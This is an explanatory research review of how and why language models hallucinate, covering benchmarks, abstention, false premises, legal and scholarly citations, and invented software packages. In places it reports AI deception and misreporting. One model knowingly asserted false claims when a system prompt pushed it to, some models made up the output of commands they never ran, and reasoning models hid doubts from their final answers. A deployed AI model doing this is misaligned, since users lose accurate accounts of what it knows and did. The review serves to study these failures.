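- With thinking, it knew about 95% and 79%.

Even with thinking, the model failed on about one in five rare facts, compared with one in twenty popular facts, mostly because it could not recall facts it had stored. All these facts come from English Wikipedia. Open-weight models have done much worse on facts from Arabic Wikipedia.

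*LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles on subjects the model came up with. In a sample of 1,000 subjects, 433 had no Wikipedia article. The researchers found usable evidence on the web for 311 of these. That evidence confirmed 57.6% of the model's statements about them, contradicted 0.6%, and didn't settle the remaining 41.8%. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of statements were confirmed and 1.2% contradicted.

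*LLMpedia* concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects. Its figures don't establish this, because many of the unverifiable statements may be false, and a model that picks its own subjects can avoid those it knows nothing about. Still, the figures help correct the impression given by tests made up of questions that models find hard.

### Dates, numbers and names

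Questions about dates heavily influence the best-known scores. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, 32.8% of the questions in the original SimpleQA ask for a date and 24.1% for a person's name. Among the date questions, 119 ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that is bad at dates will get a low score overall, which is one reason Google researchers rebalanced the answer types in SimpleQA Verified.

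These percentages are shares of the questions, not of the errors. Comparing a model's scores on different types of answer in SimpleQA Verified would not show which type is hardest either. When the researchers had too many questions of one type, they preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This exaggerates the error rate for any type that had many questions to choose from, because more of its easy questions were removed.

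Choosing hard questions can also hide differences between topics. *MultiHal* (2025) reports Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on SimpleQA questions by topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Excluding video games, which had six questions, the scores ranged from 0.30 for television to 0.39 for geography. SimpleQA's writers looked for difficult questions in every topic, so this narrow range doesn't show that models know all these topics equally well.

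*HalluEntity* (2025) labeled names, numbers and other short units in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. About 15% of all units were wrong, compared with 36.2% of numbers and 13.4% of people's names. The rate for names was probably this low because the prompt had already supplied the name that came up most often.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real conversations with 25 models. Questions about dates, times and calendars had an error rate of 60%, tied with mathematics for the highest of any topic. Some of those questions require calculation, so the figure doesn't measure how well models remember dates.

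Whether a numerical answer counts as wrong depends on how close it has to be. One SimpleQA question is how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 as wrong. SimpleQA Verified accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. It allows a margin of about 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but small counts must be exact. Only about 100 of the 1,073 questions received a margin, but this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4, equivalent to about 20 more correct answers.

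Models can easily produce a wrong date because they can know what kind of answer a question needs without knowing the answer. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) gives the example of a model that said the American lithographer Lillian Richter was born in 1932, when the correct year is 1915. Even a model that had never stored the year could tell that the answer should be a year, probably in the early twentieth century, but dozens of years fit that description equally well. A question whose answer is a country has about 200 possible answers, while one that asks for an exact date within a single century has about 36,500, so a guess at the date will nearly always be wrong.

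A wrong date will also nearly always look right. A birth year of 1932 is plausible for an American lithographer. Unlike most wrong dates, though, this one comes with a clue. Richter worked for the Works Progress Administration, a US government agency that closed in 1943, so a reader who knew this could work out that someone born in 1932 would have been a child at the time.

Other errors are hard to notice for similar reasons. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 245 wrong answers that models had given in Japanese. Many replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another. Most of the 375 wrong numerical answers in a second set had the same number of digits as the correct answer, although these errors were induced on purpose. People are more likely than models to make noticeable slips, such as leaving out a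 digit or using the wrong unit.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that specialists, too, rarely noticed false authors, journals or other details in an AI system's references. One specialist noticed a mistake only because it was in their own name. The system worked from documents, so the study is evidence about what readers notice, not about how well models remember references.

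### When a stereotyped guess is right

Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely with the type of fact. Models were most accurate when asked what country something was in or what sport someone played, and for these questions the subject's popularity often made little difference. They were less accurate about occupations, authors and film directors, where the larger models did much better on popular subjects than on less popular ones.

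The likely reason is that models can guess countries and sports. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and a model that doesn't know an object's color can say red and sometimes be right. Some questions contain their own answer, such as the one asking for the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, which is Marseille. Correct guesses like these make a model appear to know more about obscure subjects than it does.

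The same habit also produces false answers. When GPT-3 was asked what country Pierre is in, it answered France, but the question was about the capital of South Dakota.

How well guessing works depends on the relation:

- **Birthplace.** GPT-3 correctly answered that Zijah Sokolović was born in Sarajevo. It may have known this, or it may have chosen the largest city in the country that the name suggests.
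- **Occupation.** GPT-4 described Tj Singh, known for the film *John Carter*, as an actor. Actor is a good guess for someone associated with a film, but Singh worked in visual effects.
- **University.** GPT-4 wrote that the computer scientist Josef Kittler had received a doctorate from the University of Surrey. The degree was from Cambridge. Kittler has long been a professor at Surrey, so the model may have given the university that most often appears with the name.
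- **Author or title.** There are too many possibilities for a stereotype to help much, as with the titles that chatbots invented for Adam Kalai's dissertation.
- **Award year.** A model may know roughly when someone received an honor and still miss the year, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did by one year with Mary Engle Pennington.

Newer tests are designed to exclude lucky guesses. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman et al.) uses only four relations, chosen because each has many possible answers. This makes accuracy a better measure of what a model knows, but also makes error rates higher than on a natural mix of questions.

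### Facts that change

Most of the tests described so far, including SimpleQA and WikiProfile, leave out facts that change. According to Bang and colleagues, SimpleQA's questions also had to be answerable in 2023. Sun and colleagues dropped attributes that change, such as the last rocket to launch from a site, and most subjects that were too new. The resulting error rates don't cover questions about who holds an office or what something costs.

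If a fact changed after a model's training text ended, the best the model can do from memory is decline to answer or give the date of its information. Kazei's comparison of small models showed that some decline such questions far more often than others.

If a fact changed shortly before the training text ended, the text contains both the old answer and the new one, but the old one has had years longer to accumulate. Pan and colleagues found that the more the documents favored one of two competing answers, the more often models gave only that one. If changed facts follow the same pattern, a model may name a former office-holder even though its training text mentions the successor. This is an inference, because the study looked at disagreements between sources and did not separate out facts that had changed.

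### Namesakes

An obscure subject is harder still if it shares a name with a famous one. *Head-to-Tail* includes the question "Who authored Choke (published in 1996)?", with the year added to tell similar titles apart. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 still named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, probably because its training text linked the title to Palahniuk far more often.

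Models can also mix up people who have different names but similar careers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests this with pairs of scientists such as Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold. Both have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and a different award or honor tells them apart. The researchers also wrote 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

Some apparent confusions come from ambiguous questions. The expected answer in PopQA for Michael Shelley's occupation is "singer-songwriter", but an applied mathematician has the same name. A model that correctly describes the mathematician gets no credit. The question about Pierre has the same flaw, since it doesn't mention that Pierre is a city. PopQA's templates supply only a name, so its error rate for people and places with namesakes is probably too high.

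## Which ways of asking draw out false answers?

A model asked when an obscure album went gold may invent a date, guess correctly or answer "I don't know", depending partly on the question's wording. Wording matters most when the model hasn't learned the answer. It also matters when a question has no true answer, because the model must detect this to avoid giving a false one.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

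A multiple-choice question is easier than an open-ended question about the same fact, partly because a guess is more likely to be right. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and otherwise picks at random from *n* options, its expected accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 55% on average. On an open-ended version of the same test, it would score about 40%, because blind guesses almost never succeed. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong choice would bring the average multiple-choice score back to 40%, but guessing would still raise the model's expected score whenever it could rule out even one wrong option.

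Options also help a model that isn't guessing blindly. The model only has to rank the right name above the three wrong options, rather than above every other name it might produce. Gemma 2 9B strongly preferred "BMW" to "Volvo" when asked who makes the Volvo B58 bus. If the options were Volvo and three companies that the model ranked even lower, it would probably choose correctly. If BMW were on the list, it would probably still be wrong. So the difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends heavily on whether the options include the wrong answer the model is most likely to give. Listing the options can also help a model recall a fact, which may be why reverse questions stopped being harder than direct ones in WikiProfile's multiple-choice version.

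Giving a model a list of options encourages it to guess, because the list implies that one of them is right and usually leaves out "I don't know". Some tests check for this by removing the correct option, as Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *AbstentionBench*, a large collection of tests of whether models decline to answer when they should. The model then has to reject every option. Ordinary multiple-choice tests don't require this, so a high score on one gives little information about how often the model would invent an answer of its own.

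### Questions about things that do not exist

When a question is about an invented person, place or product, any specific answer is false. Bang and colleagues invent animals, plants and medicines by mixing existing names, and have language models make up businesses, events and products. They ask about an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* in one prompt and a printer from the brand JetPrintIMIO in another. They can generate new names for every test, so a developer can't prepare a model by training it on the old ones.

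The table shows this kind of question and two others that call for more than a direct answer. The dog question comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the replies are illustrative.

| Problem | Question | Bad reply | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented subject | What does *Penapis lusitanica* eat? | It hunts small insects at night. | I don't know of an animal with that name. Is the spelling right? |
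| False premise | Why did Einstein's theory of relativity win the Nobel Prize? | The committee recognized that it had changed our idea of time. | It didn't. Einstein's prize was mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. |
| Missing information | A vet prescribed my dog 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? | A dose for a weight that the model has assumed | That depends on her weight. How much does she weigh? |

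Şenol and colleagues included 750 questions about invented people, organizations, places, scientific concepts and works in their August 2026 test of 14 models. They report a combined score for these questions, which can be converted into a range for how often each model invented an answer. No unqualified answer about an invented thing can be right, so the score reduces to

0.75 × (1 − *w*) + 0.25 × (1 − *m*)

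Here *w* is the share of questions the model answered without qualification, and *m* is its average stated confidence in those answers, from 0 to 1. Because *m* must lie in that range, each score limits the values *w* can take.

| Model | Score on invented things | Unqualified false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (highest score) | 0.932 | 0–9% |
| Amazon's Nova Pro (tenth) | 0.330 | 56–89% |
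| Lowest-scoring model | 0.106 | 86–100% |

By this measure, the worst model described nearly everything it was asked about, while the best rarely did. The whole test also covers recent events, obscure facts and details missing from a document. Across its 3,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 gave an unqualified false answer to 16%, DeepSeek V4 to 32% and GPT-5.4 mini to 63%. The test allowed only responses produced without thinking, and the final comparison included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures don't show how often those models invent things.

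The figures are also probably too high. Software sorted the responses by fixed rules, and when people relabeled a sample of 560, the software's rate of unqualified false answers was about 15 percentage points too high on average. The software overestimated this rate more for other models than for Claude models, which exaggerated the gap between them. Still, the same four Claude models had the highest overall scores when the researchers used the human labels for the sample.

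A model can also avoid inventing things by declining most questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, gave an unqualified false answer to 11% of Şenol and colleagues' questions, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. But when Bang and colleagues asked both models about facts from Wikipedia, Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the questions and got 18% right, while GPT-4o declined 4% and got 53% right. Haiku's low rate of false answers may therefore be due as much to a general tendency to decline as to recognizing that something doesn't exist. Some models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so recognition probably plays some part. A better test would pair each invented name with a real one that is about as obscure, which Şenol and colleagues acknowledge theirs doesn't do.

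### Questions that take something false for granted

A false-premise question is harder to handle than a plain question about the same falsehood, because it assumes the falsehood and directs attention to something else. Anthropic tests this with made-up concepts, fictional theories and nonexistent research. It asks about each one directly ("Does X exist?") and then indirectly ("How do people typically apply X?"). In the version it used for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, a model passes only if it rejects the premise both times.

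Anthropic considers it dishonest for a model to reject a premise when asked about it directly but accept it when the user takes it for granted, because the model is going along with something it knows to be false. A more innocent explanation is that an indirect question may fail to make the model recall what it knows about the premise, as with the trick question about Moses and the ark. Rewarding a model for disagreeing with users would help if it is knowingly going along with them, while a failure of recall might need training to check a question's assumptions before answering.

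Claude models improved enough on these questions that Anthropic had to make the test substantially harder for its April 2026 results. Claude Mythos Preview was the most consistent model on the new version. In the June comparison, Anthropic ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first and Mythos 5 second, with Mythos Preview behind them.

Factual knowledge does not explain that order. In Anthropic's results on AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5 answered about 73% of the questions correctly and Opus 4.8 about 58%. But Opus 4.8 abstained more often, on about 21% of questions compared with 6% for Mythos 5. A model that abstains more often may also challenge questions more often, although two models are too few to establish this.

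### Questions that no one could answer as asked

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 sets of questions. More than 35,000 of the questions have no definite answer as worded. Some of these have false premises, and others ask about things that nobody knows, that depend on personal opinion or that may have changed since the model's training. The rest leave out necessary details or don't make clear what the user wants. Many are about mathematics or a supplied document, so the results cover more than answering from memory.

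The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty, added caveats or pointed out the problem. A small language model made these judgments and agreed with people on 88% of a sample.

In a test of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, the models almost always declined to answer one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never declined on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better. The average rate of declining was almost the same across Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

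Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants that developers had built them from. Abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is meant to help most. Some of the questions were mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted everything before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing details and solved the resulting problem.

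Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but did not improve its abstention on unanswerable ones and sometimes made it worse. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

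The likely cause is the reward used in training. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed the model Tülu 3 through its post-training. Learning from examples and human preferences mostly made it abstain more when it should. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then made it abstain less, as one would expect if that training rewarded correct answers but did not reward pointing out that a question had no correct answer.

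This pattern does not hold for all reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, handled two sets of false-premise questions better than GPT-4o did, though changing o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects. Later tests of reasoning, such as PhantomBench, have also had mixed results.

Anthropic's 2026 tests suggest that newer models handle missing information better. In one set of 500 prompts, the user mentions something that isn't there, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation. In another, the user asks the model to run a command or read a file when it has no tool for doing so. Earlier Claude models often made up the output of commands they had never run, while Mythos Preview consistently said it lacked the tool. However, the tests exaggerate its lead over Claude Opus 4.6, since Anthropic chose the prompts partly because Opus 4.6 had failed on them.

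### Permission to abstain and demands for precision

Telling a model that it may decline is the simplest way to reduce false answers. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) describing when the model should not give a definite answer. The prompt increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubt that it improves a model's reasoning about uncertainty.

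In a SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues told models that they would lose a point for a wrong answer, which raised their net scores by 3 to 20 points. The experiment used newer models, though all of them now have successors. The benefit seems to depend on how much a model guesses by default.

Other instructions make honest answers harder by requiring more detail than the model remembers. Suppose a model remembers that an album went gold in October 2018 but has no idea which day. It can answer correctly if asked for the month, but if it must give an exact date, a guess will be wrong 30 times out of 31. The user would learn more from "October 2018, but I'm not sure of the day".

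An instruction to give only the answer rules out that reply. It also leaves no room to correct a false premise or ask for a missing detail, and it hides any doubt that a longer answer might show. A model can still reply "I don't know", but then the user doesn't learn the month either. How often current models guess under such instructions would depend on their training, and researchers could measure it by asking the same questions with and without the instruction.

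### When the user insists

A user can also suggest a wrong answer in the question. Anthropic added incorrect solutions to mathematics and science problems, presented either neutrally or with pressure to accept them. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached the correct answer about equally often under both conditions, and more often than any of the Opus models.

Opus 4.8 had beaten both of them on the false-premise test, so the two tests evidently measure different things. One reason is that a model passes the science test only by solving the problem, so a weaker model might fail without being influenced by the user. Giving the model the same problems with no suggested solution would show how many of its errors come from the suggestion.

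The MASK benchmark measures pressure more directly, by checking whether a model contradicts a belief that it stated when nothing was pushing it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported these rates on 904 prompts:

| Claude model | Contradicted its own belief |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 4.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 6.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 8.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 9.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% |

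Newer models don't always do better. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It wrote that the Moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it toward those claims. In its thinking, it identified the claims as false but treated the request as "low-harm".

These count as lies rather than gaps in memory under Ren and colleagues' definition. Resisting pressure doesn't protect a model from ordinary hallucination. Sonnet 5 contradicted itself least often, but Anthropic found that it answered 26.5% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, compared with 20.9% for Mythos 5.

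Repeatedly asking "Are you sure?" pressures the model without giving it new information. Whether this helps depends on which answers the model changes. Suppose 80 of its 100 answers are right, and when challenged it changes a fifth of them, regardless of whether they are right. It loses 16 right answers and changes 4 wrong ones. If 2 of those 4 become right, it ends with 66 right answers instead of 80.

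A challenge improves accuracy only if the model changes its wrong answers much more readily than its right ones. In this example, if the model changed only 2 of its 80 right answers, it would have to correct at least 3 of its 20 wrong ones to improve its accuracy. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether a change is a correction or a new error, so the model's agreement after several challenges is poor evidence that the new answer is true.

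### Questions that need several facts

A question that depends on several facts gives a model more chances to make an error. If the model recalls each fact with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* facts right with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Facts needed | 90% recall of each | 95% recall of each | 99% recall of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
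| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Errors are rarely independent. A model that gets one fact about a person right is more likely to get others right, so the chance of a completely correct answer is higher than the table's figure. With four facts at 90% each, the chance of getting all of them right could be as high as 90%, if the errors always occurred together, or as low as 60%, if no two ever did.

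In a chained question, each fact determines what the model must recall next. Suppose someone asks where the author of the 1996 novel *Choke* was born. GPT-4 wrongly attributed that book to Chuck Palahniuk. Even if it then recalled Palahniuk's birthplace correctly, its answer would be wrong and would not show which step failed.

Abstention reduces the number of false answers to chained questions but doesn't eliminate them. A hypothetical model gets 90% of single facts right, gets 5% wrong and declines the other 5%. When a question depends on a chain of four facts, the model declines if it is unsure of any of them. If the four results are independent and any wrong fact makes the final answer wrong, it answers correctly 66% of the time, declines 19% of the time and answers wrongly 16% of the time (rounded). That is about three times the error rate for single facts, although the model is just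 as cautious about each fact. Asking for the intermediate facts as well would not make the model more accurate, but it would let the user check them. A user who saw Palahniuk's name, for example, could look up who wrote the 1996 novel.

Requests for complete lists are difficult because the chance of missing at least one item grows with the length of the list. If a model has an independent 90% chance of recalling each of ten items, it will recall nine on average but all ten only 35% of the time. It may also add an item that doesn't belong, which is a hallucination rather than an omission. Scoring a list by its share of correct items penalizes either error lightly, while requiring a perfect list penalizes both equally.

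Asking for a fixed number of items can also draw out false answers. If a researcher has written six papers and someone asks for ten, the question wrongly assumes that ten exist, and a model that follows the instruction exactly has to invent four titles. Asking for "any papers you are confident about, even if there are only a few" removes that assumption and allows a shorter list.

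## Which subjects and languages are most affected?

Invented court cases and research papers are the best-documented hallucinations because anyone can check whether a case or paper exists. That doesn't mean models are less accurate on law or scholarship than on other subjects. Subjects are hard to compare fairly, and error rates can vary as much within a subject as between subjects.

### Comparing subjects on one test

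No model was best in all six domains of *AA-Omniscience* when the first results came out in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

These results rank models within each domain, but they don't show which domain is hardest, or whether the same one is hardest for every model, because the published chart colors each domain on its own scale, from its worst model to its best. If every model scored 30 points lower in law than in business, the chart would look the same. Artificial Analysis's current results page still scales domains this way, along with programming languages within software engineering.

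Even unscaled scores wouldn't show which subjects are most affected, since questions in one domain may ask for finer detail than questions in another. The grader's instructions include one question about which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case, and another about which version of the programming library NumPy first accepted an empty list for a particular setting. Few lawyers or programmers would know either answer. Keeping only difficult questions can also make an easy subject look harder than it is. A fair comparison would need questions whose answers appear about equally often in the training text, since rarity is the most likely shared cause of errors in these subjects.

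The domain results are more useful than the overall ranking for choosing a model. Someone who needed a model for medical questions, for example, would have learned more from Grok 4's lead in health. The original test's 600 public questions are too few for others to repeat the comparison reliably by domain.

### Court cases

The best-known early figures for law come from Dahl and colleagues, who asked chatbots about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites their 2024 results, in which hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

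UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in legal research tools. These tools retrieve legal documents before answering, so their errors aren't simply failures of memory.

Courts began to encounter hallucinated cases in 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

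Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of such cases. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
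| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the October count comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The latest comes from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), which also reports that the number of cases per quarter has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

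Part of the decline may disappear as more cases are found. If these figures are based on the date of the decision, they cover 1,390 cases and leave 944 from before 2026. But the database listed only 690 in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin probably found many of the older cases later. The counts for recent quarters are likely to rise in the same way. Courts also rule some time after a filing, so a change in models takes a while to show up in decisions.

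Nobody can calculate a hallucination rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations escaped notice. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The entries depend on who checks citations as well as who uses AI. By Vaquill's count in October, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries and lawyers for 587.

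The database also doesn't show how often the errors came from a model's memory. Vaquill found that only 117 of the entries involving US lawyers named a tool. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named products sold to lawyers, some of which look up documents.

### Why a reference is hard to recall

A paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that they could find no trace of the cited article. Its title suits the subject, and the names and journal are ordinary enough not to raise suspicion.

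Everything in that reference follows a pattern that a model can learn without knowing any particular paper. But a correct reference needs one specific, arbitrary combination of title, authors, venue, year and often page numbers and a DOI, the string that identifies a publication online. Knowing the topic helps a model guess words in the title but hardly helps with the page numbers. Each part is also another chance for error, as in any question that needs several facts.

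Some parts of a reference are harder to get right than others, though studies disagree about which is hardest. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) had models write references from memory on 50 computer science topics and found that authors were the least accurate of five parts in every model. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work on references to real papers, in which titles were the most accurate part and DOIs the least. One wrong digit makes a DOI useless or leads to another paper, but readers may still be able to find the right paper if its title has a wrong word.

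Models are more accurate about well-known papers. The same review cites a 2025 study by Niimi in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, as one would expect if heavily cited papers appear more often in training text. Models also tend to choose well-known papers when they generate references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40 and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the top tenth most cited in their field.

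### How often models invent references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten newer models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, in four fields. Naser searched three databases for each reference and scored the best match from 0 to 100, weighting the title 60% and the authors and year 20% each. References scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated.

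That cutoff gives rates from 11% to 57%, but it is too strict. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. Lowering the cutoff to 65 changes the results considerably, as the table shows for five of the models.

| Model | Hallucinated, cutoff of 80 | Hallucinated, cutoff of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
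| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, the rate falls from 42% to 17%. Many of the remaining errors are also distortions of real papers. Only 6% of the references that failed the strict test, or about 2.5% of all references, had no detectable resemblance to any publication in the databases. The share of references counted as invented could therefore be 17% or 2.5%, depending on how a grader treats a real paper with a garbled title or the wrong authors. A reader may be able to find a paper despite a garbled title, but a court or journal would still want the title corrected.

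Under the strict cutoff, the failure rate was 27% in language processing and AI, 39% in biomedical research, 42% in climate and environmental science, and 50% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that models were trained on more AI research, much of which is free online, than structural engineering research, which appears mainly in subscription journals. Every model also did worse when asked for "recent and influential" papers than for "seminal and foundational" ones.

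Xu and colleagues found even larger differences within computer science. They asked 13 models for sets of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields and checked the titles against databases and web search results. On average, 29% of references were invalid in computation and language, and 80% in digital libraries. The invalid share for individual models ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Some runs allowed web search, so these aren't purely tests of memory, though search had no consistent effect.

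Of the references that the models dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those they dated 2025. The models had probably seen few papers from 2025, and a model can give a made-up paper any year, so the 99% figure doesn't mean that they misremembered nearly every paper from that year.

GPT-5 had an invalid-reference rate of 51% in Xu and colleagues' test, although the smaller GPT-5 mini had one of the lowest rates in Naser's. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of references, which encourages models to invent some. In Naser's test, GPT-5 mini gave about half as many references as most other models.

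Asking a model for references more than once helps to catch invented ones. In Naser's study, 29% of references that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real publication, compared with 89% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a reference was real. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% were real, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more produced. These figures use the strict cutoff, so they understate how many of the one-off references were real.

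### Invented references in published papers

Invented references have reached the scholarly literature, but estimates of how many differ greatly. An audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

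Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references were invented. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives and measured how far the share without a match had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedicine), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN (social science). They projected a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

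Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025. The *Lancet* audit found half as many in more than three years of papers from the archive's open-access collection. The *Lancet* figure is probably too low, because the audit verified only 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references in its papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, but their method would also count any other increase in titles that databases can't match, such as real titles that an AI tool has reworded.

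Automated checks need careful follow-up. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 suspicious references in papers from eight AI and security conferences. People checked each one and found that only 739 were invalid, while 1,301 were real papers and 490 were websites or other nonacademic sources. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17% of references in AI survey papers were phantoms, because most of the apparent phantoms came from errors in extracting and classifying the references. The corrected rate was about 0.14%.

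People also cited nonexistent papers before they had chatbots. Xu and colleagues found that a paper in the proceedings of a 2022 security conference cited a nonexistent paper called "Heimdallr". Of the papers they checked, an average of 0.89% had an invalid reference from 2020 to 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025, so the 2025 figure can't all be due to AI.

The increase is well established because separate groups found it using different methods. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, identified nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent of the three. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that a manual check of suspicious references found 3 invented ones in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

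These counts measure the errors that authors failed to remove. They depend on how many authors use AI and how carefully they check its output, so they don't show that models are getting worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the sharp rise from mid-2024 may reflect AI tools that search the web for papers, so some of the references may not have come from a model's memory. Few of the errors are corrected before publication. When the researchers traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the unmatched references were still there.

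### Medicine and software

In medicine, how often a model hallucinates can depend more on the condition someone asks about than on the field as a whole. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o for references on mental health topics. It fabricated 6% of the references on major depressive disorder, but 28 to 29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. An average for medicine, or even for psychiatry, would have hidden this difference, which is more informative than the rates themselves because GPT-4o is now an old model.

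Models also invent software packages, which are ready-made code that a program can download by name. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current coding agents often detect a missing package when they try to install it.

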